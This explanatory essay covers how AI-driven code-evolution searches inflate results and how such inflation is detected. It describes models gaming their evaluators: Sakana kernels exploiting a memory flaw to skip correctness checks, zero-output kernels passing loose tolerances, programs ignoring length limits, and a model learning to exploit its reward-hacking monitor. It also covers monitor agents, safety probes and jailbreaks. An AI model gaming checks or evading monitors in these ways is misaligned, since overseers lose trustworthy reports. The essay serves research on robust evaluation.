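A limit on the slope lets a check at the grid points also cover the points between them. If f never changes faster than L per unit of x, and the grid points are a distance δ apart, then every x is within δ/2 of a grid point. The function is therefore safe everywhere if it is at least Lδ/2 at each grid point. In the example, L is about 157 and δ is 0.1, so the candidate would need values of at least 7.9 at the grid points. Its values there are 1, so it fails.

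A candidate can also score well by using information it shouldn't have. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) deals with singular points, where a shape defined by equations isn't smooth, such as where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians remove these points through repeated steps called blow-ups. To show that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a value that keeps falling until the singularity is gone. For some kinds of arithmetic, nobody knows a general ranking function. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to search for one that works in a simplified simulation, where he allowed the value to stall or rise for a limited time.

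In the first few runs, some candidates used the number of "exceptional divisors" created so far. Each blow-up adds such a piece to the shape, so the count tracks how many steps have been taken. A function that returns 1,000 minus the count goes down at every step, whether or not the singularity is getting simpler. It would pass the test on any short run without giving any reason to think that the process ends.

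Sometimes the evaluator computes the wrong quantity for every candidate. One of AlphaEvolve's early results concerned an inequality about functions combined with themselves in a certain way. The aim was to find a function for which the largest absolute value of the combination is small, after scaling. As *ThetaEvolve* points out, AlphaEvolve's code found the largest value and took the absolute value afterwards, so it didn't penalise deep troughs. If the combination has a peak of 1.0 and a trough of −1.6, the correct answer is 1.6, but the code returns 1.0. The reported improvement, from 1.4581 to 1.4557, therefore doesn't by itself establish a better bound for the inequality as stated. Because the code ran as written, only a comparison with the mathematical statement could reveal the error.

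### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The best-known exploit became public in February 2025, when the company Sakana AI announced a system that speeds up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and are written with Nvidia's CUDA platform. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported kernels up to 381 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, but the median speed-up over 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

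Sakana AI also released about 30,000 kernels, so outsiders could test them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a user on X examined some of them and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Another user reported that training with the system's code was three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a news article.

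Sakana AI corrected itself within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reproduces the company's statement that combining evolution with language models is "powerful but can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The company added that the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks, and said it had made the evaluator more robust.

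*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined those tasks seven months later. A newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of them, but only 1.49 times when the flawed tasks were excluded. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

In some of the flawed tasks, the correct outputs are tiny. Suppose they are all around 0.000001 and the evaluator accepts errors of up to 0.00001. A kernel that returns zeros without calculating anything would pass, and it would be extremely fast. In other tasks, the output hardly changes when the input does, so a kernel can skip most of the computation and still pass. These flaws were in the benchmark, which many other groups used, so fixing Sakana AI's own code could not have removed them.

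Sakana AI's released kernels still have some use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with them. For each of 59 problems, it checked the fastest Sakana AI kernel for gaming and moved on to the next fastest if that one failed.

### What each defence misses

**Checking outputs directly** works well when people can define a valid output. The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem do this, and the IBM audit found no invalid winner in 120 runs of either. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which stored information a language model should keep when memory is limited. In two of four early runs, the winning program scored 95.6, the same score as a model that discards nothing, because it omitted the line that cuts its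 list to the permitted length and the evaluator didn't check the length. Adding one line to the evaluator fixed this.

But people have to think of a property before they can check it. A check on length doesn't reveal a false price, and the misplaced absolute value was in the checking code itself.

**Recording task coverage** means storing how much of the task each candidate completed. PRISM's logs already contained the share of requests served, so the IBM team could exclude 22 degenerate winners without rerunning anything. They recommend storing one such number per candidate during every search. It would have exposed the transaction exploit immediately. It can't expose a program that completes the whole task but reports a false cost, as happened in Cloudcast.

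**Keeping the evaluator out of the candidate's reach** addresses that problem. The prices, inputs, correct answers and timers should come from the evaluator's own copy, and the candidate should run where it can't change them. Marking code as off limits isn't enough. In the search for memory rules, OpenEvolve applied an edit outside the passages marked for change, because it doesn't enforce the markers for this kind of edit. The standard prompt doesn't mention the markers to the model either. The researchers discarded the resulting program and reported an earlier one.

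Bérczi gave each ranking function only a fixed list of facts about the current singularity, with no history and no source of randomness. He also tested that the same input always gave the same output, which catches hidden memory. A function could still pass this test while using the number of exceptional divisors as a clock, so he had to remove that number from the inputs too.

Isolation can conflict with the task. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can improve the software another model works through. The model making the improvements needs expected answers and scores to diagnose failures, so the researchers keep it in a separate sandbox from the model that does the tasks. But some tasks require web searches, and the benchmark's answers may be online. Even perfect isolation would not have prevented the transaction exploit, because the program only had to return a short schedule.

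**Adversarial tests** are cases that people design to make a candidate fail. Whenever a ranking function passed too easily, Bérczi added harder cases. One evolved function had no violations on 71 singularities, but he later found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. He expanded the test set to 100 singularities, including the counterexample, and a new search found a function that passed all of them. Because that search used the new cases for scoring, the perfect result doesn't show how the function would do on hard cases outside the set.

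*Harmony Harness* (2026), which describes a search for software that helps a model write secure code, gives a reason to keep some tests separate from the search. One variant scored 100% on the 30 tasks used for the search, compared with 46.7% for the original version, but the perfect score was an artefact. In other runs, the researchers repeatedly found programs that assumed every task contained the same type of memory error. They now judge security on tasks that the search doesn't optimise for. These held-out tasks expose a program that has memorised its test cases, but if they are scored with the same faulty code, a program that exploits that code will still succeed.

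### Can a second AI agent catch the exploits?

All these defences depend on someone anticipating a type of flaw. An AI agent that reads each candidate's code might notice one that nobody anticipated. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a discovery system from the Japanese company NEC that includes this kind of check. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The search can't use flagged candidates as parents.

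The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the radii. When the stronger of two models, GPT-5.2-Codex, wrote the candidates, a second agent flagged 7.8% of them as exploiting the evaluator in one setup and 16.6% in another. It flagged none from the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The researchers conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. Two models on one task can't establish a trend, but the runs without detection fit the same pattern. In those runs, the stronger model's highest score was above 10 billion, while the weaker model's scores all stayed plausible.

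A score of 10 billion is impossible, and one line of geometry is enough to reject it. The circles don't overlap, so their areas add up to at most 1, and therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{26 \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88.$$

For the runs without the second agent, Ishibashi and colleagues removed all scores above 3 before reporting the best result. With the stronger model, the best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as in the best run with the agent. In the other three pairs of setups, the runs without the agent did slightly better, probably because its reviews used tokens that could have gone to more candidates. Each setup had only two runs, too few for small differences to mean much.

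The agent therefore didn't measurably improve the final score compared with using a simple upper limit. The unprotected runs also found good packings despite the exploits, although the researchers had warned that a single exploit could make the rest of a search meaningless. A fairer test would use a task like transaction scheduling, where no theorem gives such a tight limit and a fivefold improvement might be real. The study also didn't measure the agent's mistakes, either by planting known exploits to see how many it missed or by checking how many of the flagged programs were legitimate.

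Lange, Sun and colleagues report the accuracy of AI verifiers that read kernels and predict whether they will fail. They tuned three verifiers on 30 kernels each, half of them faulty. The verifiers were right 82% of the time about compilation, 80% about memory access and 73% about numerical results, where guessing would give 50%. With 30 kernels, 73% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to 86%. Screening with the verifiers still raised the share of working kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% on one class of operations. The faults were mostly ordinary errors, though, and the kernels that passed had to run on real hardware afterwards. The figures don't measure how well the verifiers would recognise a kernel that passes the hardware test by exploiting it.

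Other teams use AI reviewers but do not publish comparable figures for exploits. In *Evo-Bench*, an AI reviewer reads the complete record of each run. It caught real exploits in trials by one model, and the researchers set the scores for those trials to zero. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a judge used while training a model for machine-learning tasks, which reads code before it runs. The researchers added the judge after models learned to shuffle a sample answer file at random and submit it as a solution.

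Training experiments also suggest that a reviewer doesn't have to be very accurate to help. In *Steering RL Training*, less accurate monitors still reduced reward hacking, but the model's coding tended to suffer more. The model sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the monitors.

An evolutionary search can also exploit mistakes in its scoring. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, in which another model scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found prompts so unusual that the scoring model began to rate safe answers as unsafe, and the search then built on those prompts. The researchers replaced the scores with a judge that compares answers, which was harder to fool.

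## How much of a measured improvement is real?

A candidate program can do the whole task without exploiting a flaw in the evaluation and still be worse than its score suggests. The score may include luck, the search may have fitted the program to the test cases, or people may have compared it with a weak baseline. These errors are much smaller than those caused by exploits, but a search that keeps the highest of thousands of scores tends to select the ones most inflated by luck.

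### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a search produces n programs that are all exactly as good as the one it started from. Each score is the true value plus an independent random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The errors average zero, but the search reports the highest score, so what matters is the largest error, M. For any positive number t,

$$e^{t\,E[M]} \le E[e^{tM}] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} E[e^{t e_i}] = n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

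The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the next because M is one of the n errors and every term in the sum is positive. Taking logarithms and choosing the t that gives the lowest limit leads to

$$E[M] \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

For 2,500 programs, the limit is about 4σ and the actual average is about 3.5σ. If σ is one percentage point of accuracy, a search that found no real improvement will typically show a measured gain of about 3.5 points. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

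The limit grows slowly with n, reaching only 4.5σ for 25,000 programs. Averaging repeated runs shrinks it faster than testing fewer programs does, because the average of r runs has an error of σ/√r. Four runs per program therefore halve the bias. With 2,500 runs in total, testing 625 programs four times each, rather than 2,500 programs once each, lowers the limit from 4σ to 1.8σ.

Another remedy, which takes less compute, is to rerun only the winner after the search ends. The new runs have no selection bias, however many programs the winner beat, because they were not used to choose it. But they come too late to help the search, which may have used up its compute building on programs that scored well by luck. POLCA therefore scores the leading programs again during the search.

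In a real search the programs do differ in quality. If their true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, then a program that scores x above the average is on average better by only

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,x.$$

On average, half of a measured lead is real when the standard deviation of the programs' true scores equals that of the measurement noise, and a tenth is real when it is a third as large. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume the programs are independent, whereas candidates in an evolutionary search descend from one another. Still, measured leads are probably least reliable late in a search, when the top programs are nearly equal.

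The amount of noise in a score depends on the evaluator. Two of the Berkeley tasks, PRISM and Cloudcast, give a program the same score every time. The transaction evaluator draws a new random workload for each evaluation, so *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) rescored the best program of each run before comparing methods.

### AlphaEvolve's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) gives an unusually frank account of this problem. The team used probes to detect prompts that ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that estimates something about a text from a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing that text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth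 as much as having a second language model judge each prompt.

The simplest kind is the linear probe. If x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens of a prompt, and w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, the probe returns

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

and flags the prompt if f is above a threshold. An average has an obvious weakness. One harmful request inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code hardly moves it. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this didn't solve the problem. When the team trained one on short prompts, it missed 88% of the attacks in very long ones.

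The team gave AlphaEvolve this attention probe as a starting program, and it tried about 2,500 designs in a single run. The evolved probes came to use the highest value across the tokens instead of an average, an idea the researchers had also thought of themselves. The table compares them on test data. The last column is a weighted average over nine kinds of error, with false alarms on ordinary prompts counting most.

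| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Jailbreaks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (the start) | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve, early in the run | 7.8% | 42.3% | 2.87% |
| AlphaEvolve, end of the run | 4.8% | 11.3% | 2.53% |
| Hand-designed, the team's choice | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.64% |

The improvement over the starting probe is probably not luck. The team resampled the trained versions of each design and repeated the selection many times, and AlphaEvolve's final probe beat the starting one in more than 96% of these trials. It performed about as well as the hand-designed probe, which came out ahead in 51% of trials. The search's score did not include jailbreaks (prompts reworded to get past safeguards), and both evolved probes caught fewer of them than the starting probe did.

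Kramár and colleagues say that the test results improved less than one would expect from the progress during the search. They believe that a large early drop in the error came from "climbing randomness". A probe's training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and some seeds happen to do better than others on a particular score. A design could therefore rank higher because it drew a good seed. In response, the team changed the evaluator to train each design from several seeds. They also simulated a simplified search, with assumed distributions for real improvements and for noise, to judge whether to use more computing time to reduce the noise.

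For the final comparison, the team trained every design from 100 seeds, picked the seed with the lowest error on separate validation data, and reported that seed's test error. For the starting probe, the seed picked this way had a test error of 3.5%, while the lowest test error among the 100 seeds was 1.8%. Had the team picked the starting probe's seed by test error, the probe would have looked better than AlphaEvolve's design, which had a test error of 2.5% with its seed picked on validation data. Some of the gap between 3.5% and 1.8% may reflect seeds that really are better, but only another set of data could separate those from seeds that scored well by chance.

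Even this careful study has a data leak, because the search scored its candidates partly on long prompts, a kind of data that the team otherwise kept for the final evaluation. The evolved probe also gained the most on long prompts. The researchers doubt that this distorted the results much, because the evolved design also did well with a different model on other classification tasks. However, it only equalled the starting probe on those tasks, with a median score of 0.983 out of 1 for both. Stronger evidence for the gain on long prompts is that the hand-designed probe, which no such search had tuned, missed even fewer long attacks.

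The size of the improvement also depends on how the metric weights each kind of error. The team first counted missed attacks a fifth as heavily, then changed the weighting once after seeing that the resulting probes missed too many. Under the original weights, the starting probe has an error of 0.94% and AlphaEvolve's has 0.96%, so there is no improvement. The reason for the change was sensible, and the paper prints both sets of results. But anyone who tries several metrics and reports the one that shows the largest improvement is selecting from noise too, even if they ran only one search.

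### Fitting the test cases

Repeating a measurement removes luck that varies from run to run. It does not correct for overfitting, because a program that suits the particular test cases will get the same inflated score on them every time.

The evaluator tests the policy for spare cloud machines by replaying traces, which are records of when such machines were available. Suppose every trace came from a data centre where the machines become unavailable at nine each morning. A policy that moves its jobs to full-price machines at 8:55 would score very well on these traces, but would waste money anywhere with a different pattern.

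Cheng and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what difference it makes. They set aside 70% of their data for testing. One search scored its candidates on all of the remaining 30%, and the other on only 3% of that 30%, which contained a single pattern of availability. The policy from the narrow search did worse on workloads it had not been scored on. The paper charts the comparison but its text gives no figure for the loss, so the experiment supports the warning but does not show how many traces are enough.

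The team's main result for this problem only partly guards against overfitting. The search used 30% of the traces, and the average saving of 7% over the best published policy comes from the full set, which apparently includes that 30%. If the saving were 12% on the traces used in the search, for example, it would be just under 5% on the others. Reporting the two groups separately would take almost no extra work and would show how large the saving is on traces the search did not use.

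### What makes a comparison fair

An improvement is the difference between two scores, so it can also look too large because the baseline's score is too low. One cause is giving the baseline a smaller computing budget, which Oved and colleagues corrected for by counting tokens.

The Gemini study contains a similar case. The researchers built an automated attacker that had ten turns to get a harmful answer past a probe, learning from its failures as it went. They compared it with simply repeating the first turn. If a first attempt works in 4 of 20 trials, ten independent attempts work at least once with probability

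$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{4}{20}\right)^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

Across 100 harmful requests, plain repetition succeeded more often than the learning attacker at every number of turns above one. Without repetition as a baseline, the rise in successes from turn to turn would have looked like learning.

Neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks, went through the same correction in the late 2010s. Researchers had mostly compared the networks their searches found with networks that people had designed. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that picking at random from the same set of possible designs was competitive with leading search methods. Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues found that the search methods they tested did about as well as random choice on average, probably because people had already limited the set to mostly good designs.

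In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues had a language model write programs at random for nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The random programs matched AlphaEvolve on two problems, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. The researchers suggest that some of the improvement credited to the search comes from how people formulated the problem. The formulation doesn't explain all of it, because the random programs didn't match AlphaEvolve on the other seven problems.

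Comparing a single run of each method is not fair, because the ranking can depend on how many runs a user can do. Suppose three runs of search A score 10, 12 and 20, while search B always scores 15. A single run of A scores 14 on average, which is worse than B. But if users run each search twice and keep the better result, the three possible pairs of A's runs give 12, 20 and 20, an average of 17.3, which is better than B.

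Oved and colleagues did this calculation for OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with 40 runs of 200 candidates for each method and task. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve was ahead for a user with one run (0.0304 against EvoX's 0.0296), but EvoX was ahead for a user with 40 (0.0352 against 0.0350). The order of the methods also changed on the other systems and mathematical tasks, except circle packing, where they nearly tied.

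This is good evidence against ranking methods by one run, but weaker evidence that EvoX is the better choice for a user with 40 runs. Each method has only 40 runs, so its figure at 40 is the score of its single best run, and a second set of 40 might reverse the order again. The paper acknowledges that a few lucky runs set the top scores, and repeats its charts without those runs.

The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new method. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom retuned a standard type of neural network from the 1990s and found that it beat newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it. Kramár and colleagues nearly used a poorly tuned baseline themselves. On the public classification tasks, their linear probe scored 0.81, but a linear method from earlier work had scored 0.94 on the same kind of data. They traced the gap to training settings that suited larger probes,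 and used the stronger result as their baseline. That cut AlphaEvolve's apparent lead from about 16 points to 3. The linear probes in their cyberattack comparison may be poorly tuned in the same way.

Comparing a new algorithm with a weak competitor exaggerates the improvement, just as failing to tune a strong competitor does. The Berkeley load balancer is 146 times as fast as the open-source program it started from, and about five times as fast as an AI laboratory's unpublished version. Both figures are correct, but the larger one mostly reflects how slow the open-source program was. Few research teams can make the second kind of comparison, because it requires access to a laboratory's private code.

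Finally, an apparent discovery may be a solution that was already in the language model's training data. That probably explains how one search by Cheng and colleagues went from a random ordering of transactions to the best published scheduler. Two of their other results are harder to explain this way, because the laboratory's load balancer was not public and they knew of no published solution for the version of the scheduling problem without the original limits.

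Memorisation doesn't make a program any worse, so an operator who needs a scheduler can use a memorised one as well as a new one. Memorisation does matter for claims about what a search can discover. The best control for those claims is to have the same model write programs without the search, since it has memorised the same papers either way.

### What to hold out, how often to look, and when to stop

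A random split shows whether a program has fitted particular cases. To learn whether it copes with new conditions, people have to hold out whole kinds of case. Kramár and colleagues deliberately used ordinary non-coding prompts for validation and coding prompts for the test. They also kept very long prompts for the final evaluation, apart from the leak into AlphaEvolve's score. Somebody had to predict how real use would differ from the training data, and the split can't protect against a difference that nobody predicted.

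The held-out set also has to be large enough. Its error rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}},$$

where p is the true rate and m the number of cases. One of the Gemini test sets has 431 attacks that a language model disguised as stories, and AlphaEvolve's probe missed 27.6% of them. The standard error is 2.2 points, so a difference of one or two points between probes on this set would mean very little.

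Held-out results become less reliable each time people use them to choose or change a program. If people test k finished programs on the held-out set and keep the best, the winner's score again contains selection bias. For equally good programs, this bias averages zero when k is 1, about 1.5σ when k is 10, and about 2.5σ when k is 100, where σ is now the error of the held-out score. The bias can grow faster when each result influences the next program.

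Kramár and colleagues recommend running a small search, checking where the held-out results lag behind the search's own score, fixing the evaluator, and then running a larger search. This is sensible, since the lag is often the only sign that something is wrong. But after two or three rounds the held-out data has shaped the evaluator, so the final claim needs to be tested on data that nobody has looked at. That is easy to arrange when data is plentiful, but the Berkeley team had 106 traces for the multi-region version of the cloud problem, and every trace kept for a final test is one the search can't use.

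Stopping a search as soon as a noisy score passes the old record is also likely to exaggerate the improvement, because an unlucky measurement of the same program would not have ended the search. Fixing the length of the search in advance avoids this, but the right length is hard to know. In the IBM runs, EvoX reached its best result for PRISM with 60 candidates per run, and the remaining 140 did not improve it. Oved and colleagues found no way to predict the best length without first doing the runs.

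A long search doesn't always overfit. Late in the Gemini run, the programs began to include comments about "Holographic Attention", probably because one prompt asked for crazy ideas. Yet the final design did better on the test data than the early one and missed far fewer jailbreaks. Someone who stopped the search when the code became strange would have ended up with the worse probe.

### EPOCH's frozen replays

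Most of these rules can be written into the search system, as in *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026). Each task begins with a contract that fixes which data the search may use, which data are withheld until the end, the evaluators, the budget, the code that may be changed and the kinds of claim allowed. With every candidate, the language model has to provide a reason it should work, a prediction of how large the effect will be and a test that could prove it wrong. EPOCH records failures as well as successes, so later proposals can take them into account.

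When the search ends, EPOCH freezes the chosen program and replays it outside the search, so the outcome can't influence the choice. Each check finds a claim supported, refuted or unresolved, whereas an ordinary pass/fail score has no unresolved result. Only a supported claim passes. If a program sorts 32 unseen lists correctly and faster than a standard routine, the claim that it was faster on those lists is supported, but the claim that it is faster on every list is unresolved. One wrongly sorted list would refute the claim that it always sorts correctly.

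Guo and colleagues compared EPOCH with four other systems on AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up numerical programs. Each system could make 48 calls to a language model per task. On the 12 tasks used during development, EPOCH scored 0.65 and the next-best system, AdaEvolve, scored 0.53. They then froze the programs and ran those that qualified on 32 new inputs per task. EPOCH's lead over AdaEvolve was 0.04 on these inputs, down from 0.12.

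The replay covers only seven tasks and a different set of programs, so the two leads aren't directly comparable and don't show that two-thirds of the lead was overfitting. The average also combines very different results, from an advantage of 0.48 on one task to a deficit of 0.27 on another. Comparing the same programs before and after the freeze would show how much of each score remained.

The researchers removed parts of EPOCH one at a time on six other tasks to see which ones matter. Without the step that tries to prove candidates wrong, the average score fell from 77 to 36. This drop may overstate the step's importance, because they rescaled each task's scores so that the worst version got 0 and the best got 100, so a tiny difference between the best and worst versions counts as much as a large one.

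EPOCH still relies on much that it doesn't verify. The contract can name the wrong metric or hold out data that doesn't resemble real use, and a simulator that omits an important condition will omit it in the replay too. The same model writes a candidate and proposes the test that should refute it, so it may overlook the same problem in both. Guo and colleagues say that the procedure doesn't guarantee "correctness beyond evaluator coverage". If the evaluator accepts false prices, as Cloudcast's did, a frozen program that reports them will pass again. EPOCH allows for a replay with independently written checking code, which could catch the error, but somebody has to base that code on what the task means rather than on the original evaluator.

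## How do people tell a surprising discovery from an error?

When a search returns a score far above all earlier ones, people can't tell from the number alone whether to publish the result or debug the evaluator. Usually one of five explanations applies. The evaluator may have a bug and compute the wrong quantity, as happened with a misplaced absolute value in one of AlphaEvolve's early results. The candidate may exploit a flaw in the evaluation, or it may have scored well by chance. It may work but repeat an idea that somebody published years ago, or it may be a real discovery.

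### What each check can rule out

Rerunning the program with fresh random numbers shows whether its score was luck, but a program that reports false prices will report them again. Someone who hasn't seen the evaluator can expose bugs and most exploits by writing a second one from the problem statement. Removing parts of the program one at a time shows which parts produce the score. If a scheduler scores just as well without the code that does the scheduling, the score comes from something else. A literature search can find earlier versions of the result. The most demanding check is to explain why the program works, because a good explanation predicts something nobody has measured yet, such as the score on a much larger problem.

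Bayes' rule shows how the checks add up. If an explanation H has probability P(H) before a check, and the check has outcome D, then afterwards

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(D \mid H')\,P(H')}.$$

In an invented example, a team has a surprising score and thinks a bug is the most likely cause and a real discovery the least likely. A score due to luck has a 2% chance of being repeated in a rerun. Independent code confirms the score 5% of the time if the cause is a bug, and 10% of the time if it is an exploit. A literature search misses a known result 20% of the time. Finally, the team explains the program and makes a prediction, which comes true 10% of the time if the score came from a bug or an exploit. The result always passes a check if its cause is not one of those listed for that check.

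| Explanation | At first | After the rerun | After independent code agrees | After the literature search finds nothing | After the prediction comes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 40% | 47% | 10% | 16% | 3% |
| Exploit | 30% | 35% | 15% | 24% | 4% |
| Luck | 15% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Known result | 10% | 12% | 49% | 16% | 26% |
| Real discovery | 5% | 6% | 25% | 41% | 64% |

The rerun hardly changes the chance of a real discovery, because luck was never the main suspected cause. Once the independent code agrees, the program very probably works, but its result is twice as likely to be known as new. A team that announced a discovery at that point would probably embarrass itself. If whoever wrote the second evaluator had copied the first one's mistake, the two would agree whether or not there was a bug, and the third column would be no better than the second.

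In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. According to an article reposted by SoylentNews, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. A rerun or an independent evaluator would not have caught this mistake, because it was about whether the solutions were new, not whether they were correct. The episode also suggests that language models can be good at searching the literature for existing solutions, which OpenAI's staff had failed to do.

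### AM and Eurisko

People sometimes agree on what a program produced but disagree about what caused it. Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 heuristics for building new concepts and rating how interesting they were. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and at the conjecture that every whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Mathematicians already knew all of this, but they were surprised that a program could get there from sets, apparently by following general rules about what is interesting.

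In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared the claims in Lenat's thesis on AM with its detailed account of the program. The thesis presented AM as a simple, uniform system, but they found the details didn't match. Some important steps, including the one from sets to numbers, seemed to depend on rules written specifically for them. If so, removing the rule for numbers should have stopped AM from reaching them, while removing a general rule should have mattered much less. Lenat had run some experiments of this kind, but Ritchie and Hanna found the descriptions in the thesis too incomplete for anyone else to rebuild AM and repeat them.

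Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different explanation the same year, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by editing these programs. One of their examples is a test for whether two lists are equal. It checks that the first elements are equal, then applies itself to the rest of both lists. If an edit deletes the condition on the first elements, the test only checks that the lists run out at the same time, and so have the same length. The concept of "same length" leads easily to the idea of a number.

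Small edits to Lisp programs for mathematical concepts often produce other mathematical concepts, because Lisp itself grew out of mathematics. A large part of AM's success therefore came from Lenat's choice to write the concepts as Lisp programs. When he applied the same kind of edits to the heuristics, nearly all the results were useless, because a short Lisp program isn't a natural way to write a heuristic. If AM's strength had been its general rules about what is interesting, one would expect it to have worked better on heuristics.

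Lenat built Eurisko, AM's successor, to improve its own heuristics. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat couldn't see why. Instead of trusting the rating, he watched the heuristic run and found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Eurisko also helped design the fleet that won a national tournament of a spaceship war game in 1981. The tournament was an outside test of the fleet, against human opponents and under the organisers' rules, but winning it didn't show how much of the design was Eurisko's. Lenat ran Eurisko overnight, and between runs he sorted through its results and steered it towards promising ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. These percentages are a guess; measuring his share would have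 required running Eurisko without him and having him design a fleet without Eurisko.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He used a reconfigurable chip, whose cells can be rewired by loading new bits, and limited the search to a corner of 100 cells. The evaluator loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it both tones and measured how different its output voltages were. Thompson left out the clock signal that keeps ordinary digital circuits in step, so that the search could use whatever the physics of the chip allowed. After about 5,000 generations of 50 circuits each, he had a circuit that separated the tones almost perfectly.

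An engineer would normally need far more components to do this without a clock. To find which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at a constant value, one after another, and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only about a third of the cells were necessary. Several of those had no wired path to the output, so they must have influenced it in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic effects between neighbouring cells.

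The design did worse when Thompson loaded it into a different part of the chip, although rerunning it in the original corner would have confirmed its score every time. It also worked reliably only over a range of about 10 °C, roughly the temperature range during the search.

Thompson's circuit really did solve the task on that particular chip, and the evaluator had no bug. But people naturally took the result to mean that the design would work on other chips of the same type, which was false and which the evaluator had never tested. People can easily make the same mistake when a search scores programs by their running time on one machine, by assuming that the programs will be as fast on others.

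Thompson didn't need a full explanation of his first evolved circuit to make a more reliable one. In later work he evolved circuits on several chips at once, held at different temperatures, and obtained one that worked on all of them. He knew which conditions to vary from his work on the first circuit.

### Forty-eight multiplications

Nobody doubted that AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result was correct, but there was a good deal of confusion about whether it was new. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications by the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of blocks, and applying his method to both the grid and the blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues reported a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which have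 a real and an imaginary part.

A method of this type forms 48 products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix, A, by a weighted sum of entries of the second, B. Every entry of the answer, C, is then a weighted sum of the products:

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_{i,j} u^{(r)}_{ij}\,a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{j,k} v^{(r)}_{jk}\,b_{jk}\Big), \qquad c_{ik} = \sum_{r=1}^{48} w^{(r)}_{ik}\,m_r.$$

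For the method to be right for all matrices, each a·b term must have the correct weight in each entry of C. That gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. The weight must be 1 in 64 of them and 0 in the rest.

The program that AlphaEvolve evolved finds the weights by numerical optimisation, so it returns values like 0.4999998 instead of exactly 0.5. Weights that almost satisfy the equations don't prove that an exact method exists, because some approximate methods need fewer multiplications than any exact one, and their errors shrink only as the weights grow without limit. The evaluator therefore rounded the real and imaginary parts of each weight to the nearest whole or half number before testing the equations. Google DeepMind published the weights, so anyone could repeat the test with exact arithmetic.

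The literature did contain methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, and Novikov and colleagues say so in a note. They exclude them because those methods can't be applied to blocks. Shmuel Winograd's trick from 1968 shows why. For ordinary numbers,

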